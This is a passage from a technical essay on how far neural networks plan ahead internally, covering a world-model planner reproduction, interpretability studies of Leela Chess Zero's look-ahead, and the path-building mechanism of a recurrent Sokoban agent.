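With the more accurate models, the agent failed by travelling too far. After 50 steps, it was an average of 117 and 123 units from the far goals, in an arena about 192 units across. The average was 111 units with random actions and 41 with the least accurate model. Another 100 steps helped a great deal with the least accurate model but very little with the others, so lack of time was not the main problem with the more accurate models. A more accurate model may make some extreme actions look clearly best, while a vaguer one may lead the planner to choose moderate actions, but the reproduction did not test this explanation.

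In these tests, the planner's rollouts covered 25 frames whether the goal was near or far. With a far goal, it had to choose among plans that would end well short of the goal, judging each by the distance between the predicted hidden state and the goal's hidden state. That distance serves as a value function, and it may be a poor measure of progress even when every prediction is accurate. The results are therefore stronger evidence that one-step accuracy is not enough for distant goals than that compounding error caused the failures.

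The three versions also differ in more than accuracy. The early reimplementation received one frame at a time, while the other two received three, and *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* acknowledges that this could explain the result. The two reimplementations also differed in learning rate and other training settings. Each version came from a single training run and attempted only 50 goals per condition. The ordering for near goals is uncertain, since neither of the corrected version's leads over the other two was statistically significant.

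The choice of far goals is another problem. Only recorded episodes that ran to the time limit were long enough to supply one, and the original policy had reached its target in only 91 of those 6,056 episodes. Most far goals were therefore just where the policy happened to be when time ran out, after it had failed to reach its target.

The same work shows the risk of drawing conclusions from one trained model. In an experiment planned in advance, the early reimplementation reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room. Correcting the scale of the actions given to that model cut the difference to 13 points. The corrected reimplementation reached same-room goals 6 points less often, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

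Changes to a model that hardly affect its average error can also alter plans. In the reproduction, recalculating the stored averages used to scale one model's activations changed its prediction error on new data by less than 2 per cent, but changed the outcome for 7 of 50 goals. The planner also held one action constant for five frames, whereas the models were trained on data with a separate action for each frame. That difference alone raised the corrected reimplementation's one-step error from 0.068 to 0.116.

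## How far Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead in one pass

Evidence of how far Leela's policy network looks ahead has to come from its activations because, unlike MuZero, the network has no separate model to query.

The version that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word, so each square has its own activations in every layer. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, each using a 64 × 64 grid of attention weights. Finally, the network scores each move from the activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square).

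The network's design includes some of the rules of chess. For each square, the input includes a fixed code for the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move, and a filter removes illegal moves before the scores become probabilities. The filter applies only to the current position, so it can't correct mistakes about later positions.

Although Jenner and colleagues ran the network without Leela's search program, the network had been trained on search results. An earlier Leela network played games against itself, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search. The policy's training target is the share of the search's visits that each move received (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). If a search visited one move 600 times out of 800, the target for that move is 75 per cent. The target doesn't include the line of play that led the search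 to favour the move, so training encourages the network to work out future moves only to the extent that doing so helps it predict the visits.

### Evidence of the third move

A strong player can handle many positions by habit, so Jenner and colleagues looked for ones where habit was likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation of at least three moves (the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move).

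The researchers discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's moves more than a 10 per cent probability. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent in the position where it is played, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles passed. The findings therefore describe hard tactical positions that the full network gets right and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict.

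In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has found the checkmate, its activations should contain information about the rook move before it chooses.

To test for look-ahead with activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each position, such as removing a pawn. They kept changes that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the small network's evaluation of that move. They then patched activations from the altered position into the full network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

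They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

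The important square is the altered square in early layers, the third move's target in middle layers, and the first move's target in late layers, where the network needs the information to score the move. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), moves some of the information from the third move's target to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight through which the first move's target receives information from the third's. In more than a tenth of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

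Other heads appear to work out what the third move would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 whose weights follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. In the example, they would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but could not easily represent what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles whose solution continued past the third move, blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking the right heads at a random square, had little effect.

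A probe trained on the network's activations after layer 12 could predict the third move's target square when given the first move's target. It was right 92 per cent of the time on puzzles it had not trained on, while probes on a randomly initialised copy of the network reached only 15 per cent.

This evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. These make up 83 per cent of the selected puzzles but only 47 per cent of the original ones. In the remaining selected puzzles, all the effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

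### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most puzzle types. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect in most of the types tested. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

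The effect also depends heavily on which moves land on the same square. Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, using the same digit for moves that share a target. In the pattern 11223, the opponent captures on square 1, the player moves to square 2, the opponent captures there too, and the player's fifth move lands somewhere new. Three patterns that begin in the same way show how much the fifth move's influence can vary:

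| Pattern | Last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that made the fourth move | Barely any |

The fifth move is equally far away in all three patterns, so distance alone can't explain the differences. There is also no obvious reason for a world model to be least accurate for 11233, which ends in a simple capture. More likely, such a capture is often easy to foresee or makes little difference to the first move, so the network has less need to use it.

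The third move shows the same ordering, and the seventh partly follows it. L12H12 also responds to similar patterns at different distances, and in some puzzles it carries information to the first move's target from the fifth or seventh move as well as the third. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in other lines. Cruz infers that the network has learned general mechanisms that it applies at several distances. Some patterns, including 12334 and 12344, don't fit the proposed rule.

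Patching the target square of an opponent's move (the second or fourth) hardly changes the network's choice when no other move shares that square, although probes can find these moves in the activations. Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations for the second move. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or the first move may look just as good when the opponent's best reply is hidden.

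Cruz also tested whether the network weighs more than one line of play. This required puzzles with two plausible first moves, each leading to a clear continuation, and only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The lines were only three moves long, and the four groups for which Cruz reports results contained between 36 and 111 puzzles each. Still, the result is what one would expect if the network judges each first move partly by its continuation. It is evidence that the network compares lines, which is one part of search, but it doesn't show how the network generated the two lines.

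*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for BT4, a newer Leela network. The study broke the network's computation into many small components, called features, and found the 100 that most influenced each candidate move. For the network's top two moves, the two sets overlapped by 7 per cent on average, and by less than 2 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. The overlap doesn't measure how many plies each assessment covers.

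### Would a constant error rate produce this pattern?

The probe's 92 per cent accuracy at the third move allows a rough test of the model-error explanation. If the network finds the third move by simulating two plies (its own move and the opponent's reply), and every probe failure comes from an error in that simulation, the error rate would be about 4.1 per cent per ply, since 0.959² is about 0.92.

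Each later move by the same player requires two more simulated plies. If the error rate stayed constant, the probe should be right about 0.92² = 85 per cent of the time at the fifth move and 0.92³ = 78 per cent at the seventh. Its accuracy would first fall below one half at 17 simulated plies.

An error rate that fits the third move predicts that the probe will be 85 per cent accurate at the fifth move and 78 per cent at the seventh. Cruz presents the measured accuracies as curves and describes them in words. He calls the fifth-move accuracy high for puzzles in which all five moves have different targets, which may or may not be consistent with 85 per cent. At the seventh move, in puzzles where every move after the second lands on a new square, the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, which is far below 78 per cent.

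The comparison is loose because the probes were trained on different puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had about 15,700 training puzzles, most of them involving a recapture on the first square. Cruz had about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, divided among many patterns, so the probe for each pattern had far fewer examples. Cruz's filter was also weaker, since it required the network to find the first three moves but not the fifth or seventh, and it didn't require the opponent's reply to be easy to foresee. These differences could all lower the probe's accuracy at the seventh move even if the network's world model were just as good there.

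The 92 per cent figure comes only from puzzles that the network solved, so if the network does simulate, the figure probably leaves out many of its failures. But some of the remaining 8 per cent may be the probe's mistakes rather than the network's. The 4.1 per cent estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

The model-error explanation could fit the results if the error rate rises for positions further ahead. Those positions differ more from the one on the board, so the network may represent them less accurately. But this explanation needs a separate measurement of how accurately the network predicts them, because a rising error rate can be made to fit almost any decline.

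Another of Cruz's results is harder to explain with a simple rollout. In puzzles where all five moves have different targets, the probe was less accurate on the fourth move, which is the opponent's, than on the fifth, which is the player's. In a step-by-step simulation, the fifth move depends on the position after the fourth, so errors in the fourth should carry over. The network might represent opponents' moves in a way that is harder to probe, or the same fifth move might work against several replies. Either way, probe accuracy is an unreliable measure of how many simulated steps are correct.

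These probes also can't distinguish between a network that represents no seventh move and one that represents a definite but wrong move. Both count as failures, because the probe's target is always the correct line. The difference matters because the model-error explanation predicts confident wrong lines. To look for such lines, researchers could run the network on each successive position, record the line it would play, and train a probe to find that line in the network's activations for the starting position.

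### Does the network simulate successive boards?

A rollout would produce a whole board after every ply, but the experiments on Leela have found only future moves, which probes recover as the squares that pieces leave and land on. Cruz also found that patching the squares that pieces leave has almost no direct effect, though a simulated board would have to show those squares as empty. The network could store this information elsewhere in its activations, so the result doesn't rule out simulation.

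The order of computation doesn't clearly match a rollout either. In the pattern 11223, attention head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's target square directly to the target squares of both the third and first moves. A head reads all its squares at the same time, so it can't carry information to the third move's square and then pass the result on to the first move's. At least some information about the fifth move therefore reaches the first move's square without going through the third move's at that stage.

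The best evidence that the network does something like simulation comes from attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. When the network uses rook heads to compute which squares a rook would attack from h4, before any rook is there, it applies the rules of chess to predict part of a future position. That prediction can be right even if the network never represents the rest of that position.

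Some of this knowledge seems to be very accurate for the current board. Lin and colleagues checked features in BT4 against simple rules. In every case they sampled, one feature was active only on squares the player's knight could reach. Another marks squares that an opposing rook covers along a rank (a row of the board), and 99.3 per cent of its activations fitted the rule. Neither feature was active everywhere its rule applied, perhaps because other features cover the remaining cases.

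BT4 uses this information when it chooses a move. In one position, the player's queen can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because the opposing rook doesn't defend that square. Lin and colleagues copied the activation of the rook feature to h7, which made the pawn appear defended, and the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. This shows that the network uses an accurate representation of what a piece can do now. Measuring how accurate such features are for positions several plies ahead would matter more for the model-error explanation.

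The network's design also helps it with single moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how BT4's type of network adjusts its attention to the geometry of each position. In one example, a component that handles geometry directs attention from a rook's square to squares a rook's move away, while another component picks out important pieces. Together they identify a pinned knight. The network can find this kind of relation in a single attention step, without simulating any moves.

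If each simulated ply needed its own group of layers, longer tactics should rely more on later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) offers indirect evidence against this. The study used Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the computation behind forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper. Longer checkmates didn't produce a larger shift. For mates in one, two and three, the extra shift relative to the network's best other move was 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, with overlapping margins of error. Maia-3 is a different network with eight layers, so this doesn't settle the question for Leela.

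Leela may instead have learned to recognise whole tactics without simulating them. A certain arrangement of king, rook and pawns might prompt both the knight sacrifice and the rook move that follows it, without Leela representing the position in between. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Both would leave readable traces of future moves that affect the first move, and the limit at about the seventh move could just as easily come from the length of the patterns Leela has learned as from accumulated errors in a simulation.

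### Solutions that the network finds and then loses

Sandmann and colleagues show that a missed tactic does not always mean the network's simulation failed. They fed each layer's activations into the part of the network that normally produces the final move probabilities, which gave a ranking of moves after every layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output.

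They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the earlier tests on them. Patching the third move's target again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles that the network solved.

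Sandmann and colleagues conclude that lookahead works normally in the forgotten puzzles. Some failures of lookahead could explain part of the gap between 79 and 90 per cent, though probes on random networks also did worse on these puzzles. The timing of the loss is stronger evidence for their conclusion. In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's top choice after the last attention step, the last point at which squares exchange information, and the network lost it only in the processing that followed.

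In the forgotten puzzles, the network usually replaces the winning move with a safer one. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles and starts with a check in 77 per cent, while the network chooses a quiet move in 68 per cent. In 97 per cent, however, its value output, a separate estimate of who will win, rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move.

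To test whether a preference for safety causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that protect the player's king, reduce the opponent's threats or create threats of their own. Later layers gave increasing weight to safety. They then altered the activations in layer 13, just before the final layer, so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

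The same change raised the network's success on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. It also led to solutions for 34 per cent of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore solutions the network had already found. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles in general, because their answers are often sacrifices, and this general benefit may account for some of the 71.7 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the 71.7 per cent is probably higher than the share caused by caution alone.

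The training target doesn't require this caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. They think these positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games but not in these positions.

Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4 that involves looking only one move ahead. In the position with the queen and the pawn on h7, BT4 gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8 per cent and immediate checkmate only 28.8 per cent. When they removed the player's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7 per cent. Suppressing the feature that detects the g2 pawn had almost the same effect. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. Whatever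 the exact cause, compounding error can't explain the mistake, because the checkmate is only one ply away.

### Success at longer checkmates

Success on puzzles doesn't measure lookahead directly, because a network can find a solution and then lose it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested BT4 without search on forced checkmates of different lengths. At each of its turns, BT4 saw the new position and had to choose a move that kept the forced mate. BT4 has the same number of layers as the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, but more activations per square.

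The last column below is a rough estimate of how often BT4 gets the first move right. Each estimate is the success rate divided by the rate for a mate one move shorter, which assumes that a correct first move leads to a typical shorter puzzle.

| Checkmate in | Plies to checkmate | Whole line correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% |
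| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% |

By this estimate, BT4 chooses the right first move about three-quarters of the time when checkmate is nine plies away. This doesn't show that it looks nine plies ahead, because it may choose a check that drives the king into the open without having found the mate, then work out the remaining moves as later positions arise. Its failures are just as ambiguous, since it may have found the mate but chosen a safer move.

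Further training improved these results without adding layers. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for about 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for winning. Some versions of this training were guided by BT4's original move probabilities. Of these, the version that did best on the main set of 100,000 puzzles raised success at mates in four from 77 to 81 per cent. The gains came from puzzles the original network had nearly solved. The correct move was its second choice in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed, and the training recovered no solution to which it had originally given a probability below about 5 per cent.

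This fits the finding that networks often represent a solution without choosing it, although a move can also rank second for reasons unrelated to lookahead. Another experiment suggests why the preference for safer moves might persist. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 directly on puzzles, its accuracy on the main set rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it became much weaker in complete games, losing 730 of 1,000 against the original network and winning 169.

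## How far the Sokoban agent plans and how it builds the plan

The Sokoban agent plans much further ahead than Leela's network. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) put its readout distance at about 50 steps because a probe still predicts the agent's pushes with more than 90 per cent accuracy that far ahead.

The agent plays on boards of 10 × 10 squares. The outer squares are always walls, which leaves an 8 × 8 area, and each board has four boxes and four targets. The agent can't undo a push. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

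The Sokoban agent's network, DRC(3,3), has only 1.29 million parameters. It is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The numbers in its name refer to its three layers and the three passes, or ticks, it makes through them at each step. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate world model, and it was not trained to predict future states. It learned by trial and error over about two billion steps, after which it solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels and 77 per cent of a medium-difficulty set.

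The layers are convolutional, so they perform the same calculation at every square, using activations from that square and its eight neighbours. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Researchers can therefore look up what the network stores about a particular square.

### What the 50-step figure measures

For each square, the probe uses only the activations at that square to predict the direction in which a box will next leave it, or "no visit" if no box will leave it again. Boxes cross only some of the squares on a board, so a probe that always predicted "no visit" would usually be right.

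This doesn't seem to inflate the 50-step figure, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as the share of actions that the probe predicts 50 steps before they occur. A probe that always predicted "no visit" would score zero. But the figure doesn't count false alarms, such as an arrow on a square that no box ever leaves.

The probe's F1 score, which penalises false alarms, is 86 out of 100 over all future pushes. The published definition doesn't make fully clear whether correct "no visit" answers raise this score. They probably add little, because the score drops to 51 at certain points early in hard levels. Always answering "no visit" would be right more than 51% of the time, since 36 of the 100 squares are outer wall and boxes never cross many of the rest.

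In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) dealt with the imbalance by scoring each of the five possible answers separately and averaging the scores, so the most common answer counts no more than "left" or "up". They trained and studied a separate agent of the same design. Their probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the board alone, so the probes were not just computing the solution from the board.

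The 50-step figure also leaves out the first five steps of every level, because the plan is still forming then. At the sixth step, the first one given to the probe, the network has already run 54 layers in sequence. It then revises the plan after every new observation, so the result doesn't show that the network can plan 50 steps ahead as soon as it receives a board.

The probe recovers a map of arrows but not when each push happens, so an arrow for a push 50 steps away can be correct even if an earlier arrow is wrong. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the whole plan is right 90 per cent of the time. Those 50 steps also include walking between boxes. In such a small playing area, a plan that covers them probably consists of several fairly short routes, one for each box, which the network can compute at the same time.

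### Does the agent follow the plan?

To test whether the agent uses this information, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations at a box's square so that the probe predicted a different direction. The agent followed the edit 49 per cent of the time on average. It often didn't when the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent. The edit has three chances to succeed in this best-case figure, while the average includes failures where the agent avoided an obviously bad push.

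Bush and colleagues tested whether edits could change a whole route. They built 200 levels in which one box could reach a target by a short or a long route. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and they initially added an arrow pointing the box towards the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route 56 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to the agent's walking route worked 90 to 99 per cent of the time. These levels were much simpler than ordinary ones, but an edit counted as a success only if the agent followed the entire altered route.

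The agent can change its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing it to follow a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

### How the network draws a path

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights to find out how it builds its plans. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which store directions of movement. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. If "box right" is active on two neighbouring squares and "box down" on the next, the three squares form a path that goes right, right and down.

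Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later direction in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

The channels predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead without a trained probe. When a random square that a box will leave in a given direction is compared with a random square that it won't, the relevant channel is more active on the first at least 95 per cent of the time. This measure doesn't depend on how common "no visit" squares are, and the board has so many of them that false alarms could be fairly numerous compared with real pushes.

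The path channels also carry most of the plan from one step to the next. The researchers erased older information from these channels by replacing their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone. The share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. It fell by 41 per cent when they did this to only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the 37 non-path channels.

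The network starts a plan with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square's activations affect its neighbours. The kernels that take the board as input activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading up to each target.

Other kernels then extend these fragments. If "box right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, which extends the path forward from the box. Another activates it on the square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. A third type makes turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually goes straight until something blocks it.

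The path has to stop at walls, targets and other boxes. When an extension kernel spreads activation onto one of these squares, channels that mark targets and obstacles cancel it with a negative contribution.

The agent also has to discard paths that reach a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a 20 × 20 board, where a path growing backward from the target came to a junction. It could continue straight up or turn, and it went straight because the kernel for that direction was stronger. This branch later turned right and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative activation, which the extension kernels passed back along the branch. As the branch weakened, the other branch at the junction grew until it met the path coming from the box.

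When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew its plan through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on 512 levels, at points where part of a plan faded next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the fading 85 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 49 per cent in short-term ones. The rate may be lower in short-term channels because negative activation has other uses there, such as choosing between directions.

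Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, so the mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to one training run.

### Choosing between two routes

Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. During the first step, both routes appear in the path channels, and "box down" and "box right" have similar activations on the box's square. The kernels extend the routes from both ends, but the agent can push the box in only one direction at a time.

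The network chooses through competition between the short-term channels. At each square, every direction reduces the activation of the others. A simplified calculation shows how this can turn a tiny difference into a clear choice. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and that each pass subtracts half of the other direction's activation:

| Pass | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
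| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.13 | about 0 |

In the real network, other inputs keep the winning direction strongly active. In the example Taufeeque and colleagues studied, "down" reinforced itself slightly more than "right", which broke the tie. The network had settled on a direction at the box's square by the end of the second step. When they set the weights linking the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so it doesn't erase plans for later pushes.

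The network tends to choose whichever route connects first, without directly comparing the routes' lengths. In another experiment, the researchers started it off with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. On ordinary levels, the first route to connect is usually the shorter one, because all routes grow at about the same speed.

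### A partial transition model

The extension kernels form a transition model, another term for a world model, in a limited sense. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the stop signals encode that walls block it. After the agent makes a push, the new observation triggers negative contributions that delete that push from the plan.

The model is partial because it doesn't produce a complete future board. The network works on each box separately, without first combining the boxes' predicted positions into a single state, so its one-step error is hard to measure in the usual way. Researchers can only check whether particular path extensions obey the rules.

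The network is convolutional, so it applies the same kernels to every square, and the rule for extending a path is the same on the fifteenth square as on the second. If the path is correct so far, nothing in this design makes a mistake more likely further along.

Interactions between boxes are harder to represent this way. In one level, the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target until it runs out of time. The network can often handle this situation, even though the failure looks like the kind a patchy world model would cause, with confident plans through states that can't occur. Bush and colleagues found several levels in which their agent first planned to push two boxes to one target and then, within a few ticks or steps, sent one elsewhere.

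Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the network's channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels and may encode some information about how boxes interact. Their account therefore explains how the network plans a route for one box better than how it coordinates four boxes.

### Why extra thinking steps help

Each convolution can send information only to neighbouring squares, so a long path takes several passes to complete. On the 20 × 20 board, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from each end (the box and the target) during the first four steps, or about two squares per step. At that speed, two fragments 20 squares apart would meet in about five steps.

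Thinking steps let the network build more of its plan before the agent moves. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, but performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with longer solutions benefited more, and the plan decoded by the probe grew longer and more accurate as the network kept running. Bush and colleagues also saw the plan improve over the 15 extra ticks that five thinking steps provided.

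The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon without them. In one case, it put a box where its next push blocked another box's route. With six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a workable order. A failure caused by an unfinished plan can therefore look like one caused by a faulty world model.

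The agent also gains planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. The researchers counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other levels.

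Six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that most of the circling serves to give the network more time, though some may be accidental.

More thinking time doesn't always help. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed 128 to solve another.

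A network without recurrence can also form a long plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which computes everything afresh at each step, to play Sokoban. A probe on its activations predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80 per cent accuracy. The ResNet has more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3) but solved only 59 per cent of medium-difficulty levels. Its plan became more accurate through the early and middle layers but didn't improve from one step to the next.

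### Why very long paths fade

The part of DRC(3,3) that turns the plan into an action works only on 10 × 10 boards. To test the network on larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next action from the recurrent core. The probe chose the same action as the original about 78 per cent of the time on medium-difficulty levels. With the probe, the core solved some boards with three to four times the area of those it had trained on.

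The agent did less well on zigzag boards, where a box has to travel up and down a series of long lanes. It solved these boards up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. It solved the board with the dead end at 20 × 20, but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40.

In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues traced this to activations that weakened as a path grew. On the 40 × 40 board, the network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. After they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag boards up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end board at 40 × 40. On still larger boards, the activations along its paths weakened again.

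A made-up example shows why such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose each extension passes on 80 per cent of the previous square's activation. After 15 squares, only 3.5 per cent of the original activation is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent after 15 squares and 20 per cent after 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise the share to 112 per cent, so the activation would grow along the path.

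At a factor of 1.4, the real network's plan on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop that the network could not erase, while activations elsewhere changed rapidly and at random. Stronger weights carry a good path further, but they can also make a bad one harder to erase.

The path loses some strength at every square, so the fading compounds. This differs from compounding model error, in which a simulation continues from a wrong state, because here the path seems to be correct but too weak to continue. Multiplying the weights by a constant adds no information about walls or boxes, so it probably wouldn't help if the network had the rules wrong. Too little sequential computation is also an unlikely cause of the zigzag failures, because extra thinking steps didn't help.

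The researchers think the weights are weak because the network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart. If so, the limit comes from the training levels. But the evidence comes from a few specially made boards and mostly concerns long routes for single boxes, so it doesn't rule out model error as a cause of failures on ordinary levels with four interacting boxes.

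### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues argue that their agent plans by a form of search. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, it switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. The agent also found new routes when the researchers added a wall partway through a level. Bush and colleagues compare its method to parallel bidirectional search because it extends several paths at once, from both boxes and targets.

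These examples come from hand-built levels chosen to make the plans easy to see. They show the agent replacing bad plans with better ones, but a network could do that by repeatedly correcting a single plan, without comparing alternatives.

This was one reason for the doubts Taufeeque and colleagues expressed in 2024. They looked for the values of competing plans in the network's activations and found none. The number of thinking steps a level required also had little relation to the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

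In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network compares paths in a way these tests had missed, with the strength of a path's activations acting as its value. Dead ends lower this strength, the extension kernels spread it along the path, and competition between channels selects the strongest direction. The earlier probe tested for the network's estimate of its total future reward, which depends heavily on how many steps remain. Path strength doesn't measure that reward, which may be why the probe didn't detect this form of value.

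The two-route example meets the usual definition of search, at least for a single box. The network generates two futures, compares them and keeps one, and it no longer selects one when researchers remove the connections that make the comparison. But the comparison is crude because it mostly selects the route that connects first, and the routes aren't complete futures of the whole board.

It is still unclear whether the network also searches over the order in which to move the boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. They also found that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

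## Other limits on lookahead inside a network

A network that plays chess or Sokoban has to learn what each move does, so its lookahead may be short because it learned the rules wrongly. If researchers list every transition in the network's input and the network still looks only a few steps ahead, a faulty world model is unlikely to be the reason.

### Finding a path when every step is given

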